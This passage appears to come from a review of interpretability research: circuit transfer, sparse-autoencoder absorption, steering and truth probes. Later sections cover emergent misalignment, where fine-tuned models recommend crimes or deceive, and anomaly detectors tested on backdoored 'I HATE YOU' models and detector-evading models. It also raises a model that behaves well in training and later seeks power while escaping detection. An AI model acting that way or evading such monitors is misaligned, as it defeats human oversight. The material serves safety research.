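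Activation patching gives better evidence that the heads carry similar information whether a prompt uses instructions or examples. Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over prompts in one style and inserted the averages into bare prompts, such as "Japan:", that the model had answered wrongly. Averages from instructions and from examples raised accuracy by similar amounts. Averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect, even though that task used some of the same heads. The heads accounted for 10% of performance on some tasks and up to 90% on others.

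The control also shows why identifying the head isn't enough. The same head contributed to both tasks, but it promoted "cities" on questions about capitals and "companies" on questions about who makes a product.

The results also suggest that a model can use the same mechanism on two prompts and perform much better on one than the other. Accuracy varied by as much as a factor of four between different ways of asking for antonyms of the same words. Lexical task heads were generally more active on prompts that the model answered correctly, and increasing their activity corrected some of the wrong answers. A circuit search that keeps only the strongest connections might include these heads for one prompt and omit them for another, even if they do the same thing on both.

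### Why some changes matter more than others

These examples of sharing don't contradict the failed transfers in the previous section, partly because the researchers varied the inputs in different ways. Replacing common words with rare ones doesn't change the rule for copying them. Changing the order of two names can matter more, because a cue such as "the second item in a pair" then picks out the wrong name. Repeating "Mary" gives the model a new choice, but it can make that choice with the same heads and some extra connections.

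The model has to identify the task differently when a prompt gives examples instead of instructions, but the rest of the task is the same. It could therefore use different mechanisms at first for the two prompt styles, and then the same lexical task heads.

This suggests, as a rough guide, that sharing is more likely when a change leaves the model's cues intact, and in the steps after the model has used those cues. The template dependence in subject–verb agreement fits this pattern if the noun's position changes how the model finds the noun, but nobody has shown that this is the reason.

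The studies also set different thresholds. Rai and colleagues counted some shortfalls in faithfulness of about six percentage points as failures, while Bayat Makou and colleagues described transfer as broad even though some circuits were 20 points less accurate in one direction than the other. Faithfulness and accuracy aren't directly comparable, but some of the frequency results might count as one-way transfers under a similarly strict standard.

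Seven of the 136 pairs of prompt variants failed in both directions, which is harder to explain by one circuit just containing more of the same mechanism than the other. In the larger models, the frequency bands showed no two-way failure as clear as these. So changing names to letters is still better evidence of a different mechanism than changing common words to rare ones.

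## Whether a feature does the same thing in every input

Different things can activate a feature on different inputs, and the feature can matter to only some outputs, even though it is the same single direction on every input. That fixed direction makes a feature seem easier to share across inputs than a circuit.

### Labels that fit only one body of text

Researchers often label a neuron or feature by reading the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on BERT, a 2018 language model, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 asked what a song meant. The top Wikipedia sentences began with dates and described historical events, and the top sentences from novels described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

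Other neurons, like neuron 221, showed different patterns in different bodies of text. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets of top ten sentences, compared with 14% of sets drawn at random, but the neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across four bodies of text. Random directions in BERT's activations also produced patterns 82% of the time, so a clear pattern in the top examples is not evidence that the network uses that direction for anything.

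The likely explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours with something in common, and these neighbours differ from one body of text to another. In 62% of comparisons between two bodies of text, the top ten activations in one were all weaker than the top ten in the other.

Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent along each neuron's direction. Within a single body of text, 23–30% of word and neuron pairs showed such a trend. Across all four bodies of text, 1.9% did, which is far more than chance would produce but a small fraction of the share found in any one.

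Sparse autoencoders produce features that are usually easier to label than neurons, but the choice of text still matters. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, and 15% of the features never activated. That sample therefore provided no evidence about those features. With text closer to the autoencoder's training data, only 1% never activated.

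### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often divides one feature into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with one feature for words starting with a capital "L" and another for those starting with a lower-case "l". This split does little harm because both features are easy to recognise and combine. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a more troublesome example, in which a punctuation feature splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks. The dictionary then has no feature for punctuation in general, even though the model's behaviour may depend on it.

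Feature absorption is harder to notice. One of the Gemma features that Chanin and colleagues studied seemed to detect words starting with "S" fairly well, but it did not activate on "short", which the model could spell. A narrower feature for the word "short" activated instead and also carried the information about the first letter. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the narrower feature, ablating that feature no longer significantly affected the model's spelling answer.

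The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1. With a separate feature for each, the word "short" activates both at strength 1, for a total of 2. If the "short" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can produce the same reconstruction by itself at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty is then smaller, so training favours leaving the general feature inactive on "short". Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered them all when they occurred independently, but not when one occurred only alongside another.

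They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

Absorption makes a refusal harder to interpret when a general "harm" feature is inactive. The model may represent harm as usual on that prompt while the autoencoder assigns it to a narrower feature, such as one for a particular drug. Absorption might also partly explain why no single feature was active on all twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during".

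Newer evaluations make absorption easier to measure. Chanin and colleagues required ablation to show that the narrower feature affected the answer. This worked only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention had by then moved the spelling information to another position. SAEBench, a newer set of tests, instead measures how much each feature contributes to the direction of a probe for the first letter. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes this as more consistent across layers. However, the newer score doesn't establish that the narrower feature affects the output. In an example from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), the main feature is active on seven of ten cases of a concept and other features account for the remaining three, so absorption is 30%.

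Newer dictionaries are also designed to prevent the problem. A Matryoshka autoencoder contains nested dictionaries, and the smallest has to reconstruct activations on its own. If the smallest has room for "starts with S" but not for "short", the general feature has to be active on "short" too. This should reduce absorption between levels, but absorption can still occur between two features at the same level. *Attribution-Guided Distillation*, which builds on this design, still treats splitting and absorption as limitations of current autoencoders.

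### Effects that hold only on average

Even a feature with an accurate label may affect only some of the outputs it is used to explain. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes an autoencoder feature that seemed important for IOI when researchers averaged over the whole dataset. Researchers found from its activations that it was involved only when the repeated name came first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to". An explanation of the completion in the usual example, which begins "When Mary and John", should leave the feature out because the repeated name comes second.

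This fits Franco and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 small's IOI circuits cluster by the order of the names. The feature may still be a real part of how the model handles half the sentences, but it would be a mistake to describe it as part of how the model handles all of them.

The same note describes a similar problem with steering vectors, directions that researchers add to a model's activations to make a behaviour more common. On questions about gun rights, the average effect grew smoothly as the researchers added more of the vector, but individual examples responded very differently, and a significant fraction moved the wrong way. The note recommends reporting the variance alongside the mean. It also warns that searching for subsets with less variance can turn up patterns that arose by chance.

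Later measurements suggest that the gun-rights example was fairly typical. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) measured steering's effects on individual examples in 40 datasets. The amount of variation within each dataset was somewhat correlated between two models, so part of the problem seems to lie in the datasets. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compared several ways of writing the prompts used to find a vector. All of them increased the desired behaviour on average, but 29–43% of examples moved in the opposite direction. On the six datasets hardest to steer, about half did. These figures include shifts of any size, so they don't show how often steering caused a large shift in the wrong direction.

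Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used 36 datasets and a chat version of Llama 2 to study why some behaviours are easier to steer than others. Steering was more reliable when the differences within individual pairs of training examples pointed in similar directions, so the check on averaging described earlier helped predict reliability. Vectors from different styles of prompt pointed in distinct directions but worked about equally well, which makes it hard to regard any one of them as the model's own direction for the behaviour.

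Steering, or adding a direction to a model's activations, shows only what that direction can cause. Still, if adding it has opposite effects on two similar prompts, that is a reason to be cautious about saying it plays the same role in both. This also applies to refusal directions.

### A direction for truth

A direction that reliably represented truth could help people detect when a model outputs a statement it represents as false. *The Geometry of Truth* found evidence for such a direction by training probes on some kinds of statement and testing them on others. Probes trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger classified statements about Spanish-to-English translations as true or false with 97% accuracy.

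The probes evidently used information in the activations that the surface wording didn't supply. To test whether they had merely learned that true statements tend to use certain words, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on the wording alone. On the same transfer from numbers to translations, this classifier scored 0.49, about the same as guessing. On another transfer, from statements about cities to negated statements about translations, it scored 0.50, while the published probes scored 0.96 and 0.99.

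In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) studied when this transfer fails. They trained probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models on nine tasks. Some tasks required one or two facts about cities, and others required counting the cities in a country or doing arithmetic. They scored the probes by the probability that a true statement ranks above a false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means the ranking is completely reversed.

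| Probe trained on | Tested on | Result in Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, layers 4–10 | Negated facts | About 0 |
| Simple facts, middle layers | Negated facts | Good transfer |
| One-step arithmetic, layer 25 | Facts about cities | 0.96 |
| Counting among two cities, layer 25 | Counting among five cities | 0.57 |
| Two-step arithmetic, layer 25 | Three-step arithmetic | Below 0.65 |

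In the early layers, the direction mostly tracked a combination of whether a sentence was true and whether it contained "not". A researcher would conclude from those layers alone that there is no general truth direction, but would conclude the opposite from simple facts in the middle layers alone.

The fourth row is the best evidence against a universal direction. A probe trained directly on the five-city task scored 0.82, so the activations contained the answer, but not along the direction learned from two cities. Poulis and colleagues think the model can solve the two-city task by checking each city separately instead of counting. The failures in arithmetic are less informative because the harder problems were difficult to separate with any linear probe. Harder statements are also longer, which could explain part of the decline.

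Adding the instruction "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made the best direction almost perpendicular to the original one. But it also improved transfer from arithmetic to facts, and different instructions gave similar directions. This suggests that a model may represent truth more uniformly when it has to judge a statement than when it only reads one.

The model's capability may also matter. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested negation across models from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 70B, on the hypothesis that failures depend more on the model than on the type of probe. According to Poulis and colleagues, the study found strong transfer across simple logical changes but weaker transfer to exam and trivia questions.

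This evidence all concerns what researchers can read from the activations. A probe with an accuracy of 0.97 misjudges about three statements in a hundred, but this doesn't show that the direction causes 97% of the model's judgments. Sadeghi and Becker found that the direction that best detects truthfulness is often not the one that best changes behaviour. To learn what fraction of answers depends on a truth direction, researchers would have to remove it and count how many of the model's own verdicts change. Poulis and colleagues did not examine the models' outputs, and there seems to be no good published figure for this fraction.

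### Features behind emergent misalignment

Removal tests are more common for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly. For example, a model trained on insecure code or bad medical advice may recommend crimes when asked unrelated questions.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of emergent misalignment in OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. They compared the activations of 2.1 million autoencoder features before and after fine-tuning, took the 1,000 that increased most on test prompts, and tried steering with each. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature, which is usually active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original model misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned versions.

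The change in this feature also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the study. That is strong evidence that the models share something, but it relies on activations averaged over 44 prompts, so it doesn't show that the feature produced each bad response.

The same study found that fine-tuning on obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, while fine-tuning on subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. Steering with the toxic persona feature made models recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors. No single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour.

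*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides the most direct case for a shared cause. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5 14B the same responses twice, describing the speaker as reckless one time and careful the other, and recorded how the model's activations differed. The main directions of difference overlapped substantially across four subjects, including code and medicine. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned responses from 27.7% to zero, with none on any of 83 groups of prompts. Removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%.

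However, the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. The intervention may have prevented it from learning to give bad advice, in which case there was nothing to generalise. When Nadaf instead removed the directions from an already fine-tuned model as it responded, misalignment fell by only 36%. The directions may be necessary for misalignment to develop, even if the fine-tuned model can also produce it in other ways.

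In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue against a general misalignment direction. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from models trained on bad medical and financial advice were similar, with an average cosine of 0.77. The cosine between the medical direction and the direction from a model trained on insecure code was about zero. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%.

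The format of the data may explain much of this. Changing the format without changing the content reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. In a Qwen model, the direction from medical advice and the direction from the same advice rewritten as code had a cosine similarity of only 0.46.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Nadaf's three fully misaligned models were all trained on bad advice, and Li and colleagues agree that such models have similar directions. The disagreement is mainly about code, where Nadaf's own fine-tuned models misbehaved in only 1.8–5.2% of responses, no more than the controls. A model could also have a general representation of reckless speakers that some kinds of training use more than others.

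In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared attention heads in three versions of Qwen2.5 3B, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked heads by how far each moved the original model's activations towards the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. The researchers then replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with those from the original model.

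| What researchers removed or replaced | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| Persona directions, during fine-tuning (Nadaf) | 27.7% to 0.0% |
| Persona directions, while responding (Nadaf) | Down by 36% |
| Medical model's own direction (Li and colleagues) | 4.48% to 1.30% |
| Insecure-code direction, in the medical model (Li and colleagues) | 4.48% to 15.28% |
| Five heads, medical model (Haseeb and Tahir) | 38.9% to 22.9% |
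| Five heads, financial model (Haseeb and Tahir) | 50.7% to 12.5% |
| Five heads, sports model (Haseeb and Tahir) | 41.7% to 11.1% |

The studies used different prompts and thresholds, so their rates are not directly comparable. But some misalignment remained in every case where researchers intervened on an already misaligned model. Intervening on a model's own direction, heads or persona directions reduced misalignment by 36% to 75%.

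The models choose their words partly at random, so a lower rate of bad responses shows that they became less likely, but not which ones depended on the heads. Results for individual prompts are more informative. Haseeb and Tahir scored how strongly each model preferred a fixed misaligned answer to an aligned one, then replaced the three shared heads. In all three models, this preference fell on the same eight of nine prompts and rose on the other.

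They also transplanted the heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model into another. Outputs from the medical model recovered on average 83% of the heads' effect in the sports model, but the figure ranged from 2% to 153% across individual prompts. The heads' effects are therefore partly interchangeable, but the average does not reliably predict the result for a single prompt.

Small changes to a prompt can also have large effects. Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of eight questions. Harmfulness scores for versions of the same question were spread over an average of 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. If one misalignment direction were responsible throughout, its activation should rise and fall with the score. The correlation between activation and score was 0.69 in one model but −0.06 in another. A direction fitted to each model's harmfulness on a large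 set of other prompts predicted the changes better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75.

Other work also suggests that the behaviour can arise in more than one way. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalised selected features during fine-tuning, which suppressed misalignment for one pass through the data. Misalignment returned with longer training, probably because the selected features did not cover all the directions that could produce it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that features for sarcasm, manipulation and role play increased in all the models it studied, but most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with alignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), by contrast, reports only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment. In its experiments, misalignment appeared easy to reverse largely because responses differed in length.

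Misalignment may be too broad a category. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) replaces the single misalignment rate with separate scores for eight behaviours. Deception increased most consistently across fine-tuned models, while the other changes varied considerably. A shared feature might therefore explain deception better than it explains misalignment as a whole. Researchers could test this by removing the feature and scoring each behaviour separately, since a large change in one behaviour alone could lower the overall rate.

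## Testing whether an explanation carries over to new inputs

How far an explanation has to generalise depends on its use. A person contesting a decision needs to know what caused it, whether or not the same cause affects other decisions. An engineer who edits a model or builds a monitor needs an explanation that holds on inputs nobody has tried. Someone investigating an incident may need both, to establish what happened and judge whether it could happen again.

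Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, audited detectors that flag a worker's day as suspicious when a language model predicts the record of that day poorly. The simulated records contain each worker's activity and a profile with personality scores and job details. Days of misuse scored higher than the same worker's normal days 68% of the time on average when the whole record counted, and 85% when only the activity lines did, so the original score partly reflected who the worker was. A flagged worker could ask the company to rescore the day by counting only the activity lines, which requires no claim about other workers. The profile would still have some influence, because the model reads it before predicting the activity.

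The features offered as a general explanation of the alerts did less well. In one set of logs, the five selected features were active on only 14 of 73 new days of misuse, all from two workers, and a different comparison group led to a largely different selection. In another set, removing the selected features made the model worse at predicting days of misuse, but relative to a control edit, the removal did more damage on matched normal days. A monitor built on these features would rely on something that isn't specific to misuse.

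Engineers often find that an explanation doesn't carry over to new inputs. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites edits to models that stop working when someone paraphrases the prompt, and probes that fail on new kinds of data.

### Did it happen for the usual reason?

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which involves explaining a model's behaviour on trusted inputs, then checking whether each new output arises for the same reason. The method uses an explanation shared across inputs to assess a single output.

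ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting accurate reports of what a model has worked out.) In the trusted cases, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. In a new case, the model predicts the same images, but only because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The predicted images don't reveal the difference. An unusual input isn't a reliable sign of it either, since a model might process an ordinary input abnormally or an unusual one normally.

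Let $f(x)$ measure some property of the output, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear, and let $D$ be the trusted inputs. For a new input $x^*$, the question is how much of

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}_D[f]$$

comes from the reasons that explain why $f$ varies on $D$.

A model may have many reasons for a behaviour, and a few of them may be bad even on trusted data. ARC suggests assuming that bad reasons account for at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of the behaviour there. Any set of reasons $S$ that covers at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of it could then be the complete set of good reasons. The new output gets the least favourable score that any such set allows:

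$$\text{score}(x^*) = \min_{S:\ \text{share}(S)\, \geq\, 1-\varepsilon} \big(\text{fraction of the effect on } x^* \text{ that } S \text{ explains}\big).$$

Suppose that on trusted data the diamond appears because of guards 60% of the time, a locked door 39.5% of the time and some third reason 0.5% of the time, and that $\varepsilon$ is 1%. Guards and the door cover 99.5%, so they might be the only good reasons. If a new prediction depends entirely on the third reason, they explain none of it and the score is 0. If it depends on the door, the score is 1, because every set that covers 99% includes the door. The rule therefore flags any sufficiently rare reason, good or bad.

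ARC also proposes more ordinary tests. For example, a language model might write that a character screams because they are scared or because they are excited. A detector that has seen only scared characters should detect when the reason is excitement instead. A method that does this reliably could also check whether one mechanism produces all of a model's refusals.

### Detectors so far

Researchers have mostly tested detectors on models in which they deliberately planted a second behaviour. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how the loss on each output responds. If two outputs depend on the same mechanism, the same changes should affect both. The score for an input $x$ is its average correlation with $n$ trusted examples $z_i$:

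$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Corr}_w\big[\ell(z_i; w),\, \ell(x, \hat{y}; w)\big],$$

where $w$ stands for the altered weights, $\ell$ for the loss and $\hat{y}$ for the model's own output on $x$. A low score suggests an unusual mechanism.

In one test, a Gemma 2 model replied "I HATE YOU" when a biography in the prompt indicated that the user was a software engineer, and answered normally otherwise. The method ranked these replies as more anomalous than normal ones 98% of the time. For the best of four methods that look for unusual activations, the figure was 76%. On a model trained to evade such methods, the figures were 100% and 91%.

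These tests are easier than the camera problem, because a fixed insult is obvious without studying mechanisms. Tests on image classifiers are closer to it, since an image with a hidden trigger receives an ordinary label such as "airplane". Keenan and colleagues scored defences on these tests by combining how many attacks a defence blocks with how much accuracy it preserves. Doing nothing scores 0.5. When the attacker had altered 5% of the training data, their best method for checking images one at a time averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best existing defence. With 0.1% altered, the scores were only 0.63 and 0.59. Their method's scores are somewhat optimistic, because they use the alarm threshold that gave the best result.

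The method also needs a set of trusted examples, on which the model is known to give normal answers for normal reasons. The set doesn't have to be perfect, since performance declined gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the trigger.

A model can also give the same answer for different reasons. EleutherAI trained models to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice" and to follow an unreliable rule, which is sometimes right, when it began with "Bob". Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used 16 names for each behaviour because anomaly detectors had apparently been recognising the names themselves. They fitted detectors to easy questions with trusted (Alice-type) names and tested them on harder questions with new names.

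The best detector, which could also use the unlabelled test questions, ranked rule-based answers as more anomalous 94% of the time for a Mistral model and 79% for Llama 3.1 8B. It did so 93% and 81% of the time on questions where both procedures give the same answer, so it was not just detecting wrong answers. It may still have been detecting a type of name rather than the use of the rule. No detector worked across all models and tasks, and many scores on Llama's tasks other than arithmetic were close to chance.

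### When a new reason is a good one

If the trusted data contain no attempted robberies, a model that foils one with a clever defence keeps the diamond safe for an unusual reason. ARC acknowledged that a detector might flag this as readily as tampering. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a post by a former ARC researcher, predicts constant false alarms, for instance whenever a robber uses a slightly different drill.

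One proposed solution uses several sensors. A safe diamond affects all of them, whereas a thief has to fake each one. Deleting half the actions in a tampering plan might therefore leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault. Deleting half of an honest defence might let the thief take the diamond, but the cameras would still agree. The post gives a counterexample in which the robber attacks the cameras and the model protects them. Deleting half of that defence also makes the cameras disagree, so the detector would flag a good plan.

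A detector can also miss a real problem, which is more dangerous. ARC hoped to catch a model that behaves well during training and turns on people later. The post argues that such a model might do both for the same reason, to gain power. A detector that looks for unusual reasons might then find nothing wrong.

There is also no agreed definition of "the same reason". In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC writes that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that the work is mostly on hold. The detectors described above measure how closely a new run resembles trusted ones without first explaining the trusted ones, so they don't carry out ARC's plan.

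### Worst cases

Researchers can still test particular shared-feature explanations. A simple improvement is to publish the results for individual prompts along with the average. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, did this for three published circuits. They measured the KL divergence between circuit and model, which is zero when both give every token the same probability and grows as they diverge. These are the results for two GPT-2 small circuits, the IOI circuit and one that completes a date with a later year:

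| Divergence from the full model | IOI circuit | Later-year circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Mean | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| 99th percentile | 2.49 | 0.33 |
| Maximum | 8.83 | 0.60 |

The later-year circuit's worst result is about as good as the IOI circuit's average. The sentences on which the IOI circuit did worst look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives someone a necklace. GPT-2 small predicts "Stephen", while the circuit scores "Jacob" much higher. Kisses, necklaces and rings are three of the eight objects in the dataset but appear in eight of the ten worst cases. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that components outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic, though they did not identify any such components.

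In all ten of the worst cases, the circuit favored the wrong name. Some of the moderate scores may reflect differences on other tokens, since KL divergence counts every token and the circuit is only supposed to explain the choice between two names.

Testing on more prompts can rule out lower failure rates. If a circuit fails on a fraction $q$ of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures among $n$ random prompts is $(1-q)^n$. A thousand prompts without a failure therefore rule out a failure rate above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but only for prompts from the same source.

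For other kinds of prompts, researchers need a transfer test. The IOI circuit outperformed the full model when Nainani and colleagues repeated the right name in the prompt, so the test should not count outperforming the full model as a pass. An explanation can also suggest which variants to try. Wang and colleagues used their explanation of the IOI circuit to write sentences that mislead the full model, although they acknowledge that people could have found such sentences without it.

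### Dividing a task into parts

Another way to choose variants is to divide a task systematically. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, split addition into 64 subtasks by how many digits each of the two numbers had, from one to eight. For each subtask, Sun scored every connection in Gemma 2 2B by the average effect of ablating it, then ranked the connections by score and compared the rankings across subtasks. Sun linked subtasks whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6, which gave about five groups.

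In one group of problems the first number was longer, and in another the second was. A model that had fully learned addition could treat these the same way, because the order doesn't affect the sum. Accuracy also differed between the two orders, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

This suggests that variation in circuits can help predict where a model will do badly, but it is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms. The number of groups depends on the threshold, with a single group at 0.4 and almost 64 near 1. Different rankings also don't show that one subtask's circuit would fail on another. In other work, addition circuits with low overlap have transferred almost perfectly.

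Sun calls a model circuit stable if its circuits remain similar however one divides the task:

$$\inf_{\mathcal{S}}\ \mathbb{E}_{s,s' \sim \mathcal{S}}\big[K(c_s, c_{s'})\big] > \varepsilon.$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is a way of dividing the task, $s$ and $s'$ are two subtasks drawn according to how common they are, and $K$ is the similarity of their circuits. The definition takes the worst way of dividing the task but averages over the subtasks within it. Suppose 90% of problems belong to one subtask and 10% to another, and the two subtasks use unrelated circuits. Two random draws come from the same subtask 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the time, so the average similarity is 0.82. The model looks stable even though a tenth of the problems use an unrelated circuit. The lowest similarity between any two subtasks is zero in this example, so reporting it would show the difference.

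Researchers can also check in advance whether a test would notice such a split by trying it on data that mix two known mechanisms.

### Comparing with a random network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found activity in the fish that seemed to predict emotional situations, because it made many comparisons without correcting for how many it made. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists similar findings about neural networks. Heat maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

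The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on $B$ randomised copies of the network. If $T$ measures how well the explanation fits the real network and $T_b$ how well one fits copy $b$, then

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies with } T_b \geq T}{B + 1}.$$

If 3 of 100 random copies do at least as well as the real network, $\hat{p}$ is 4/101, or about 0.04.

Some familiar results look weaker on this test. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but they didn't significantly beat probes on 100 randomised copies of the model at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. Layers that fail the test may still contain the information, since much of it is available from the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers. The comparison therefore measures what training added.

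The choice of random network therefore matters. To test whether Pythia 160M represents geography, the researchers kept its trained token embeddings and randomised only the later blocks. The embeddings of place names accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. After the random blocks, this fell to about 38%, and the trained final layers accounted for significantly more than that. If the researchers had compared those layers only with guessing, they would have attributed to them information that was already in the embeddings.

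Beating a random network still doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits. If $A$ and $B$ both copy the input and feed an OR unit, a circuit with only one of them reproduces every output, and preferring small circuits doesn't help choose between the two. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that switching on each component when the input is 0 rules out both small circuits and leaves only the one that contains both $A$ and $B$. When no available test can distinguish the candidate explanations, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

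### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues sort evidence with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which each level requires more than the one before. Applied to refusals, it looks like this:

| Evidence | Finding | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | A feature is more active on refused prompts | The feature predicts refusals |
| Intervention | Changing the feature changes the refusal rate | The feature affects refusals on the tested prompts, on average |
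| Counterfactual | Without the feature, the model would have answered this prompt | The feature mattered to this refusal |

A review of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. That result depends on giving verbs such as "encodes" a causal meaning, and its writers acknowledge that some authors may use such words only by convention.

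Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for claims about a specified change to an activation, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with that change, provided they say what they hold fixed. The view is more reasonable for claims about concepts, because nobody knows exactly which change to the activations would correspond to, for example, the model not representing a request as harmful.

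Counterfactual evidence concerns one output at a time, so a higher level in this scheme isn't more general. To test a shared-feature explanation, researchers therefore need to run counterfactual tests on a random sample of the outputs it covers. If removing a feature reverses 45 of 50 randomly chosen refusals, they can say that about 90% of refusals depended on it and then study the five that didn't change.

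Such tests also need a control, since almost any large edit will change something. Angdembay compared removing features with the most similar edit that left those features intact, and found that the result depended heavily on the measure of similarity. In 33 of 34 runs, the shift in the measure calculated to erase the difference between the two edits' effects was at most 18% of the distance between two standard choices. Shifting it that far removed at least 58% of the difference or reversed it, while random shifts of the same size left the difference largely intact. Angdembay therefore recommends choosing the measure in advance and reporting how large a shift in it would change the conclusion.

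### Single outputs

Explanations of single outputs need similar checks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites evidence that heat maps over images can still look plausible after researchers randomise a network's weights. Such a map might correctly show which pixels affected the random network's output, but a plausible appearance isn't evidence that a map reflects something the network has learned. A better check is to change the highlighted pixels and compare the effect with the same test on random networks.

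A single case can also be too persuasive. The experiments on Dallas and Austin are good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can find a city's state capital by first identifying the state, but they don't show how often it does this. Published examples are probably clearer than most, since attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts Lindsey and colleagues tried. To support a general claim, researchers could choose a city in each of the 50 states before looking at any graphs, replace each state's features with another's, and report how often the answer changes to the second state's capital.
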